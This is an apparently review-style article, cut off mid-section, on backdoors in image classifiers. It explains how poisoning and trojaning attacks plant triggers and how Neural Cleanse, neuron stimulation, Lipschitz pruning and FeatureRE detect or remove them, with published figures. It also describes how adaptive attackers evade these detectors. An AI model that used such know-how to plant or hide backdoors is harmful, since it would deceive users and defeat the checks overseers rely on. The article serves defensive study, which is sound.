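# Detecting neural network backdoors by trigger reconstruction and Lipschitz-based pruning, and the attacks that adapt to them

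## Backdoors, triggers and the assumption of abnormal sensitivity

A backdoor in a neural network is behavior that an attacker has built into the model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model does what its owner expects on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. The attacker usually wants the classifier to give every image with the trigger the same label, called the target label.

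Between 2019 and 2022, three research groups published ways to find or remove such backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small trigger, artificial brain stimulation looks for a single neuron that can force a label, and channel-Lipschitzness pruning removes parts of the network whose weights make them unusually sensitive. All three assume that a trigger works through an abnormally sensitive shortcut. Attackers who know this have since tried to build backdoors without the shortcut.

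Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), trained a network to sort color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into 43 kinds of road sign. In a portion of the training images, they put a trigger, a white square four pixels on a side, in the bottom right corner and changed the label to a target label picked at random. The trained network correctly classified 96.51% of ordinary, trigger-free images, a share known as its clean accuracy. A network trained the same way on untouched data reached 96.83%. The backdoored network assigned 97.40% of images with the trigger to the target label, a share known as the attack success rate. When Zheng, Tang and colleagues compute this rate in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), they leave out images that already belong to the target class, since correct answers on those images would otherwise count as successes for the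 attacker.

A buyer of this classifier has no clean version to compare it with and would hardly notice a drop in accuracy of a third of a percentage point.

### Two ways to plant a backdoor

The white square got into the network through data poisoning, an older attack that *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) adapted to plant backdoors in neural networks. The attacker stamps the trigger on some training images, gives them the target label and trains as usual. The network learns the trigger much as it learns any other useful feature. In the paper's street-sign experiment, the trigger was a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their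 office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Much of the later work on detection starts from observations like this one.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains why poisoning has so little effect on accuracy, using an exact analysis of a single neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud in the direction of the trigger and relabels it. Clean accuracy then changes by an amount of order π², so poisoning 1% of a class changes accuracy by about one part in ten thousand, up to a constant factor.

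Their other result bears more directly on detection. If a model's internal features stay frozen during training, the required trigger strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn its own feature, it turns into a detector for the trigger. The exponent then becomes −1/4, and the trigger need only be about 3.2 times as strong. The derivation assumes that the learned feature is the best possible trigger detector. When Seddik and Seddik trained everything by gradient descent, the learned feature kept between 60% and 95% of the ideal alignment. This gives some theoretical reason to expect poisoned networks to develop dedicated trigger detectors, at least when nobody tries to prevent it.

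The other classic method needs no training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a finished network, such as one downloaded from a public repository. The attacker picks neurons that the trigger area can excite strongly, computes a trigger that does so, and retrains the later layers until activity in those neurons leads to the target label. In their worked example, the trigger raises one neuron's value from 0.1 to 10. Across several applications, including face recognition, speech recognition and autonomous driving, the altered models made on average 2.35 percentage points more errors on ordinary data. With the trigger added, they gave the attacker's answer on 96.58% of the original data.

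They also tried using arbitrary logos as triggers, but this hardly worked because a logo changed the activations of many neurons slightly and none of them much. Arbitrary squares and flowers did work for Gu and colleagues, presumably because their training could also change the early layers and so create a detector for the trigger where none existed.

### What the attacker controls

Attackers who use poisoning can have different amounts of power. Some can only add examples to a training set that somebody else will use. A supply-chain attacker controls the training or the weights and hands over the finished model. Gu and colleagues used poisoning but assumed the stronger supply-chain attacker. In their scenario, a user sends a network design and training data to an outside company and accepts the returned model if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The company may change the training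 in any way or set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues also considered a user who downloads a model and adapts it to a new task. When they retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic sign classifier on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the trigger.

This difference in power matters for every result about defenses. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that poisoning affects the model only through the data and can leave recognizable traces in the network's internal representations. An attacker who writes the weights can choose where those traces go. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin made this argument in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), where they edited weights directly to evade many existing defenses.

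Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since given the distinction a formal basis. Suppose the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure then learns that rule from examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same procedure. Poisoning of this kind cannot implant a rule that is too hard to learn. The argument does not cover an attacker who writes the weights directly. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes the more common situation, in which the defender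 has the model's weights and a small set of clean data from the same source as the training data.

An attack is adaptive when its designer knows the defense and tries to defeat it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a defense that inspects a model's weights, then tests it against a series of adaptive attacks. The last two beat the defense, the final one by optimizing directly against the defender's formula. A high detection rate against attackers who don't know about a defense is weak evidence that it will detect adaptive attacks.

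### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues compare such failures to bugs in non-malicious models. With a backdoor, an attacker has changed the network itself and chosen the trigger. Wang and colleagues add that an adversarial change made for one image fails on others, while a trigger works on any image.

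The contrast is less sharp than that, because networks without backdoors also have weaknesses that many inputs share. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already shown that adding the same barely visible change to natural images makes state-of-the-art classifiers mislabel most of them. A defender who finds one small change that misleads a network on many images therefore needs some further reason to think the weakness is abnormal before concluding that the network has a backdoor.

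### The shared assumption

The assumption behind the three methods is that one small, fixed change to the input moves images of every class to one label, and that the network must therefore contain a path along which a small change at the input becomes a large change at the output. The standard measure of such amplification is the Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

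‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. For example, g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has L = 5, because a step of length 0.1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 0.5 and no other direction does better.

Now let m(x) be the network's score for the target label minus its highest score for any other label. For a plain stop sign m is negative. With the white square added, it is positive. If x′ is the stamped version of x, the Lipschitz constant of m can be no smaller than

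(m(x′) − m(x)) / ‖x′ − x‖.

If the margin changes from −6 to +6 over a distance of 3, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 4. The same calculation gives a lower bound for any backdoor, but it does not show that the constant is abnormally large. A clean network's answer also has to change somewhere between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, and a backdoor that wins by a narrow margin needs a smaller change than one that wins by a wide margin.

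What the detectors need is a comparison, and Wang and colleagues state theirs as an inequality. Let δᵢ be the smallest change that sends all inputs to label i, let t be the target label and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ the smallest δᵢ among the other labels.

The left half follows from the definition of a trigger. If the white square sends every input to label t, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the square. The right half assumes that the attacker wants a small trigger, to avoid notice, and that no label without a backdoor is nearly as easy to reach. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) doubted the first assumption in *ABS*, their paper on artificial brain stimulation. They argued that nobody sees the trigger until the attacker uses it, and that stealth may not matter much by then.

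Whether a change is small also depends on how it is measured. The white square covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, or 1.6% of the image. In Euclidean distance, which the Lipschitz constant uses, turning that patch from black to white moves the image one eighth as far as turning the whole image from black to white. A faint tint over the entire image could be a smaller change than the square by this measure, even though it alters every pixel.

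The other conditions can fail too. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label each triggered digit as the next digit, so there was no single target label. The network still output the attacker's chosen label on more than 99% of triggered images. Other attackers make the trigger work only on certain source classes or generate a different trigger for each image.

### Three parts of one path

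A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, processes a picture in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. The output map of one filter is called a channel, and all neurons in a channel share the same weights. In a backdoored network, some channels and neurons respond to the white square, and later layers turn that response into a score for the target label.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that this path can be narrow. In the backdoored traffic-sign classifier, they picked out the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to the trigger. The average activation of these neurons was about seven times as high on images with the white square (304.05) as on clean images (42.86). Across the models in the study, the backdoor still worked when the researchers kept only this top 1% and set all the other neurons to zero.

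Each detection method examines a different stretch of the path. Zheng and colleagues draw the line explicitly when they compare their own method, which measures how strongly a channel can respond to the input, with an earlier pruning method that measured how strongly the output responds to a disturbance of a channel. (Pruning means setting the weights of chosen neurons or channels to zero.) The methods also ask for different things from the defender:

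| Method | Part of the path examined | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | from input to label | the weights and a set of correctly labeled clean images |
| Artificial brain stimulation | from neuron to label | the weights and at least one clean image per label |
| Channel-Lipschitzness pruning | from input to channel | the weights only |

The stretches of successive layers multiply, so an adaptive attacker can choose where to amplify the trigger. Suppose again that the trigger needs an overall amplification of 4. A channel can respond with a factor of 4 and later layers pass the signal on unchanged, or the channel can have a factor of 1 and the later layers a factor of 4. Both backdoors work equally well, but measuring only the stretch from input to channel gives 4 for the first network and 1 for the second. The attacker can also spread the amplification over many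 channels, each adding a little. When Liu, Lee and colleagues published their method, they acknowledged that it assumes stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score, and they warned that it may fail against more advanced attacks.

In an early experiment on a real network, the Swedish transfer test, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.3%. The larger weights made the backdoor stronger, but they would also show up in a bound computed from the weights.

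Channel-Lipschitzness pruning has the unusual advantage of needing only a network's weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists seventeen defenses, and the only other one that needs no clean data is a filter that checks individual inputs as they arrive. But a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs. Without images, a defender can calculate how strongly a channel could respond to some change, but can't check whether that change resembles a white square, the rim of a stop sign or something no camera would ever record.

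## Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest trigger

With clean images and the network's weights, a defender can search for the smallest change that makes the network assign a given label to images of every other class. Neural Cleanse repeats this search for every label and checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the rest. Wang and colleagues designed it for a user who receives a trained network from a supply-chain attacker, has no access to the training data and doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor.

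Neural Cleanse also considered checks that need less computation. Scanning incoming images for triggers is hard because a trigger can have any shape and may fill only a few pixels in a corner. Liu, Ma and colleagues had suggested checking whether a network misclassifies ordinary inputs as one label more often than others, which a backdoor might cause. This check consistently failed on the backdoored traffic-sign classifier.

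### The search for one label

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a color for every pixel. The mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original color. Stamping the candidate on an image x produces a new image x′, computed for each pixel and each color component as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask m is 0, the picture stays unchanged, and where m is 1, only the pattern is visible. At a mask value of 0.5, a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white pattern of brightness 1 gets brightness 0.6. A solid trigger such as the white square needs only the mask values 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues also allowed values in between so that the result changes smoothly with the mask and gradient descent can improve the mask in small steps.

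For the label under test, y, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The second term is a penalty on size: |m| is the sum of all mask values, so a solid square four pixels on a side counts as 16.

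The number λ controls how heavily the search penalizes large masks. Suppose one candidate has a mask of size 16 and an average cross-entropy of 0.02, and another has a mask of size 100 and an average cross-entropy of 0.01. With λ = 0.001 the totals are 0.036 and 0.110, so the search picks the smaller mask, which has the lower total. With λ = 0.00001 the totals are about 0.020 and 0.011, so it picks the larger one. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the final trigger was small but still sent more than 99% of the clean images to the label.

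Neural Cleanse penalizes the size of the mask but not the pattern, so the "smallest" trigger is roughly the one that changes the fewest pixels. A faint tint over the whole image can be a smaller change than the white square in Euclidean distance, but its mask is much larger. Blending 10% white into every pixel of a 32 by 32 image gives a mask size of 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102, more than six times that of the square.

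Finding a trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *TABOR* that the search always ends at some solution, for every label and even in clean networks, because the function it minimizes has many local minima. Some of the false triggers they collected were huge, and some were specks scattered across the image. Others had a plausible size and shape but were on the traffic sign, where any opaque patch would cause mistakes. Neural Cleanse therefore has to compare trigger sizes across labels to decide whether a network has a backdoor.

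### The outlier test

After the searches, the defender has one trigger size for each label. The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Write sᵢ for the size found for label i and M for the median of all the sizes. The median absolute deviation, MAD, is the median of the distances |sᵢ − M|. The anomaly index of label i is then

|sᵢ − M| / (1.4826 · MAD).

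The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label as infected, meaning it is the target of a backdoor, if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large triggers because they belong to labels that are hard to reach.

If a network has ten labels with trigger sizes 15, 82, 85, 88, 90, 92, 95, 98, 101 and 104, the median size is 91. The distances from it are 76, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 9.64, so the label with size 15 has an index of 76 / 9.64, about 7.9. The next smallest, 82, has an index of 0.9. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of the two medians would give the smallest label an index of 2.9, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

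Now suppose the attacker has infected five of the ten labels, and the trigger sizes are 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 92, 95, 98, 101 and 104. The sizes form two clear groups, but the median, 57.5, falls in the gap between them, far from every size. The MAD rises to 39.5, and the smallest label gets an index of 42.5 / 58.6, about 0.7, so the network passes. Detection fails abruptly at the fifth infected label. If the 23 were replaced by a clean label of size 90, the four remaining infected labels would all have an index above 4.

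The test can't work with only two labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is then always 0.67. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both are the same distance from it. The MAD equals that distance, which makes the index 1/1.4826 whatever the sizes are. A classifier that sorts scans into healthy and diseased would therefore pass the test with any backdoor in it.

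The threshold of 2 also calls for caution. Wang and colleagues write that a value above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and they read an index above 3 as a more than 99.7% probability of infection. These percentages are the shares of normally distributed values that lie within two and three standard deviations of the center. They don't account for how common backdoors are or how many labels the defender has tested. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean labels would have triggers small enough to cross the threshold by chance, or about one label in a typical clean traffic-sign classifier with 43. Whether that happens in practice depends on the real distribution of sizes, which only experiments can determine.

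### Results on six infected networks

Wang and colleagues infected four networks using Gu and colleagues' poisoning method. One recognized handwritten digits, one was the traffic-sign classifier, and two recognized faces. In all four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. Two more face-recognition networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from Liu, Ma and colleagues, who had infected them using their own method of exciting chosen neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

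All six infected networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all of their clean versions stayed below 2. The main search used training images, which a user often doesn't have, but half of the test images gave the same separation between infected and clean networks. In every infected network, the infected label also had the smallest trigger.

The test was less precise at identifying the infected label. In the YouTube Face network, which recognizes 1,283 people, it flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones, and in Trojan Square it flagged one wrong label. A normal distribution would produce about 29 false alarms among 1,283 labels, so 23 is unremarkable. It is odder that the clean version of the same network had none. Planting the backdoor may have made other labels easier to reach as well, or trigger sizes may vary a good deal between training runs, but one network of each kind is too few to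 tell. Wang and colleagues didn't consider the false alarms a serious problem, because the flagged labels really were easier to reach than the others and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Some labels are easy to reach even with no attacker involved. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers without using the network's gradients. Whenever it misidentified the target label of an infected digit classifier, it chose the digit 8. A few added strokes turn many other digits into something like an 8. Across several datasets, the triggers it found for clean networks tended to target one such label.

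The searches are slow when there are many labels. On the YouTube Face network, each label took 14.6 seconds on average, and the whole network took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card of the time. For the two trojaned networks, with 2,622 labels each, a full analysis could take up to 17 days. Because the search comes close to its answer in the first few steps and spends the rest refining it, Wang and colleagues stopped it early and kept the 100 labels with the smallest triggers. They finished the search only for these and for another 100 labels picked at random to estimate the spread. On YouTube Face this took 1.3 hours. The index hardly changed (3.92 against 3.91), and the number of wrongly flagged labels fell to nine.

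Later tests on other networks were less favorable. Qiu and colleagues ran the original code on four large architectures, with 19 to 152 layers, each trained separately on traffic signs and on small photographs of objects. The trigger was a fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image, well within what Neural Cleanse should handle, and no attacker was trying to evade it. The method separated the clean network from the infected one in only one of the eight combinations, the shallowest architecture on the photographs. It flagged both networks in two combinations and passed both in five. As the networks got deeper, the reconstructed triggers looked less like the patch and more like pieces of the target class. The networks Wang and colleagues had tested had at most 16 layers. Even so, Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined, one of which was artificial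 brain stimulation.

Guo and colleagues also report that the method almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and position vary, and that it raises false alarms on clean networks. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Wang and colleagues, who replaced the white square with triangles, checkerboards and squares of random colored pixels and detected the backdoor every time. Guo and colleagues were presenting a competing method, which keeps the same search but adds penalties. These discourage scattered masks and require that the network still recognize the picture with the trigger area cut out, and that the trigger alone lead to the target label. However, their method assumes a more limited attacker, who uses only simple shapes in the corner of an image.

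### How close the reconstruction comes

The search also returns a picture of the trigger, which the defender can inspect and use to repair the network. How closely it resembles the attacker's trigger depends heavily on how the attacker built the backdoor. The sizes in the table are sums of mask values. The last column shows the overlap between the groups of neurons that respond most to each trigger, where each group is the top 1% of the second-to-last layer. The overlap is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

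| Network | Labels | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

In the four poisoned networks, the reconstruction appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square, with some pixels missing or in the wrong color. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may not have learned the exact square, so a slightly different patch may work better than the real trigger. The size penalty also removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. The reconstructions were as effective as the original triggers, with attack success rates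 above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the originals.

In the two trojaned networks, the reconstructed triggers appeared in a different part of the image from the attacker's triggers and were about eleven and six times smaller, but they still worked. An overlap of 0.104 means that the two equal-sized groups of neurons shared only about 19% of their members, compared with about 94% in the traffic-sign network.

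This can happen because the search looks for any small change that leads to the target label, without requiring that the change activate the same neurons as the attacker's trigger. Poisoning trained the four other networks to respond to one particular square, so few other small changes have the same effect. Liu, Ma and colleagues instead retrained a finished network around a few chosen neurons, and Wang and colleagues think that this disturbed many others. A wide range of input changes then leads to the target label, and the search returns the smallest of them. This doesn't harm detection, since any abnormally small trigger reveals the backdoor, but it matters a good deal for repair.

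### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger in three ways. The simplest is a filter that leaves the network unchanged. The defender finds the 1% of neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and rejects any image that activates them above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the poisoned networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two trojaned networks.

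To remove the backdoor by pruning, the defender ranks the neurons by how much more they respond to images with the reconstructed trigger than to clean images, then sets them to zero from the top of the list until that trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign network, this meant pruning nearly 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, which lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points. The top 1% were enough to set off the backdoor, but removing only those didn't disable it, because neurons further down the list carried the same signal.

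The effect of pruning also depended on the layer. In the YouTube Face network, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, which are used for both ordinary recognition and the backdoor, and pruning there reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, they reduced attack success to below 1% in all four poisoned networks while removing at most 8% of the neurons and losing less than 0.8% in accuracy.

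Pruning failed on Trojan Square. Removing 30% of the neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. The neurons had been ranked using the reconstructed trigger, so pruning removed the ones that trigger depended on. The original trigger relied on few of the same neurons, so most of its path survived. In real use, a defender can test only with the reconstructed trigger, and would have seen attack success fall from nearly 100% to 10% and concluded that the repair was nearly complete.

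Unlearning retrains the network instead of removing neurons. The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on some clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training data (all of it for the small PubFig dataset), put the trigger on a fifth of these images and trained for a single pass. They then measured how often the attacker's original trigger still worked. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the original trigger and with clean images only.

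| Network | Before | Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger | Unlearning with the original trigger | Training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
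| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Unlearning reduced attack success to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, in the traffic-sign network, and rose in several others. In the poisoned networks, the reconstructed trigger was clearly responsible for the drop in attack success, since training on clean images alone left the backdoor almost intact.

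In the two trojaned networks, by contrast, training on clean images alone removed the backdoor entirely from Trojan Watermark and mostly from Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor built around a few specially tuned neurons breaks as soon as training resets those neurons. The success of unlearning on these networks is therefore weak evidence that reconstructing the trigger helped. Unlearning also needs more data than detection does. These experiments used a tenth or more of the training data, and someone who has downloaded a finished network may have none of it.

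### Several triggers and many infected labels

Wang and colleagues also tested the method by breaking their assumptions one at a time. In one test, they gave a single target label nine triggers, all white squares of the same size at different places in the traffic-sign image. As they expected, one run of the method found and repaired only one trigger. Three successive runs of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. The defender can't know how many triggers there are, but can repeat the process until the search no longer finds a small one.

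Infecting many labels is a more serious problem, because the outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't plant many backdoors. But the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig networks could hold a separate backdoor for every label with no loss of clean accuracy. The backdoors began to fail only in the YouTube Face network, once they covered more than 15.6% of its labels.

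In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 labels were infected. The limits for the other networks were three of ten labels for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. All of these are well below half, the share at which detection fails in the ten-label example above. Real trigger sizes are more scattered than the invented ones in that example, and each infected label widens the measured spread further.

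Wang and colleagues reply that only the statistical test fails. In the traffic-sign network, the search still reconstructed every trigger correctly, and every infected label had a smaller trigger than every clean one. A person looking at the reconstructions could see that something was wrong. A cautious defender could also skip the test and apply unlearning to all labels. With all 43 labels infected, unlearning reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

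Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, kept the trigger search but judged each label separately, so in principle neither the number of labels nor the number of infected labels matters. Their method takes one clean image, finds a small change that makes the network misclassify it, and checks how many other images are misclassified with the same change. In a clean network, a change tailored to one image rarely works on another. If the network has a backdoor, the search is likely to find something like the trigger, which works on nearly all images.

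The average share of other images fooled is the expected transferability, ET, and its natural threshold is one half. To see why, draw two images at random. Let p be the probability that each one's change fools the other, and q the probability that neither does. The remaining cases, in which only one of the two changes works, have probability 1 − p − q and count half. So

ET = p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2,

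which exceeds one half exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. The formula holds for any network. That clean networks fall below one half is an empirical claim, which Xiang and colleagues support with experiments.

Using Neural Cleanse's patch search and this threshold, Xiang and colleagues detected the backdoors in 103 of 105 infected two-class networks, where the original outlier test never flags a network, and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. In a smaller test on networks with more classes, they used a different search for faint additive triggers. The highest value in each of nine infected networks was between 0.65 and 0.99, and in three clean networks it was at most 0.27. None of those networks had more than three backdoors, so they didn't test networks with many labels where at least half are infected, though the method doesn't depend on that share.

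### Triggers that work on one class only

Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that makes the model assign the target label to images of every class. But an attacker can plant a trigger that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs and has no effect on other signs. No small change then sends all images to the target label, so the left half of the method's inequality, that the smallest such change is no larger than the trigger, no longer holds.

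Wang and colleagues proposed searching for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target labels, then applying the same outlier test to the pairs. For 43 traffic signs, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the computation but left evaluating it to later work. They showed the modified method working on only one digit classifier, which had a backdoor between one pair of digits.

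*Demon in the Variant* (2019) tested the standard version on a much larger scale. Ordinary poisoning tends to produce a trigger that works across classes even when all the poisoned images come from one class, because the network learns to recognize the trigger separately from the rest of the image. The paper's attack also trains the network to ignore the trigger on images from other classes. In one configuration, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the chosen class and 4.7% of images from other classes.

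The test covered 1,376 infected traffic-sign networks, with every label serving as the target in turn. At the usual anomaly index threshold of 2, the original code flagged the true target label in 89 networks (6.5%) and also flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 clean labels (5.4%). An infected label was thus hardly more likely to be flagged than a clean one, and each network produced more than two false alarms on average.

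*FreeEagle* (2023) found the same weakness across four datasets and four architectures. For each setting, it chose the alarm threshold using networks known to be clean or infected, allowing about 5% false alarms. Neural Cleanse caught 75% to 100% of patch backdoors that work on all classes, but 0% to 23% of those limited to chosen source classes. Both tests used the search over all classes at once. The slower search over pairs may still catch these limited backdoors, but there is very little evidence either way.

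### Large triggers and faint ones

In the remaining stress test, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign images step by step, and the reconstructed trigger grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger could no longer be distinguished by size from those for clean labels. This limit depends on how hard it is to push other inputs into the clean labels. It was 18% of the image for digits, which are easily turned into one another, and 39% for the YouTube Face network. A later comparison with artificial brain stimulation also examined larger triggers.

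*Neural Cleanse* argues that people would notice such a large patch, but concedes that an attacker may find ways to enlarge a trigger without making it more conspicuous. One way is to blend a pattern lightly into a large part of the picture. In *FreeEagle*'s tests, Neural Cleanse still caught between 68% and 100% of blended triggers that worked on all classes. But *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that it missed a very faint pattern covering the entire image. The infected networks had anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12 on two datasets, far below the threshold of 2. The thresholds may explain part of the difference, since *FreeEagle* tuned them on networks already known to be clean or infected, which a defender with one downloaded model can't do.

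Detection was worse for triggers that recolor the whole picture, such as an old-photo filter. In the *FreeEagle* tests, Neural Cleanse caught 13% to 51% of these, even when they worked on every class. A filter computes each new color from the old one, whereas a mask and a fixed pattern can only cover the old color or mix a constant into it. At best, the search can find a patch that happens to have the same effect, and that patch may not be small.

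## Trigger searches that do not look for a small patch

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger puts the same pattern over the same pixels in every image, and it favors patterns that cover fewer pixels. Several kinds of trigger don't fit this description. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) slightly warps the whole image. Nguyen and Tran found that networks detect subtle warping much better than people do. In their input-aware attack, a second network generates a different trigger for every image. Other attackers apply a photo filter or reduce the number of color shades.

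A mask and pattern can't describe a warp. Suppose the warp shifts the picture by half a pixel, so that each pixel becomes the average of its own brightness and its left neighbor's. A pixel of brightness 0.8 whose left neighbor is 0.2 becomes 0.5. In another image the two values are swapped, and the pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A mask and pattern can produce both changes only if the mask value is 1 and the pattern value is 0.5, which paints the pixel gray in every image. But the warp doesn't change an image with a brightness of 0.2 throughout, so no mask and pattern fits all three images.

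Mask size is also a poor measure of how conspicuous such a trigger is. A warp changes pixels along nearly every edge in the image, so its mask is very large, but a person would hardly notice the change.

### FeatureRE: searching inside the network

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for something that all these triggers have in common inside the network. A trigger that works on any image has to override the rest of the picture, so once the network has recognized it, other features should no longer affect the answer. They therefore based their method, FeatureRE, on the assumption that a few neurons in the last convolutional layer take nearly the same values in every triggered image, while the others still vary with the picture.

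If the layer had three neurons and the trigger always set the third to about 7, the activations of all triggered images would lie near a plane at height 7. Wang, Mei and colleagues call the corresponding set in a real network a hyperplane, although strictly it is one only if the trigger fixes a single neuron.

They checked this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using networks infected by six different attacks. Using the real triggers, they selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and plotted the overall strength of those neurons' activity. Most triggered images had similar values, and clean images did not. This is suggestive, but two images can have the same overall strength even when the individual neurons have quite different values. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, reports a more direct test.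 In a network with a patch backdoor, the researchers kept the trigger-related activations and replaced the rest with activations from 100 random clean images. The network still chose the target label 95.32% of the time.

The search itself reuses the formula of Neural Cleanse, applied to activations instead of pixels. If a stands for the activations of a clean image in the last convolutional layer, FeatureRE changes them to

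(1 − m) · a + m · t

and passes the result through the rest of the network. Here the mask m selects neurons and the pattern t gives their new values. Pixels have a fixed range, but activations don't, and an unrestricted search could choose values that no image would ever produce. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, which alters images, and sets t to the average activation that the altered images cause in the selected neurons.

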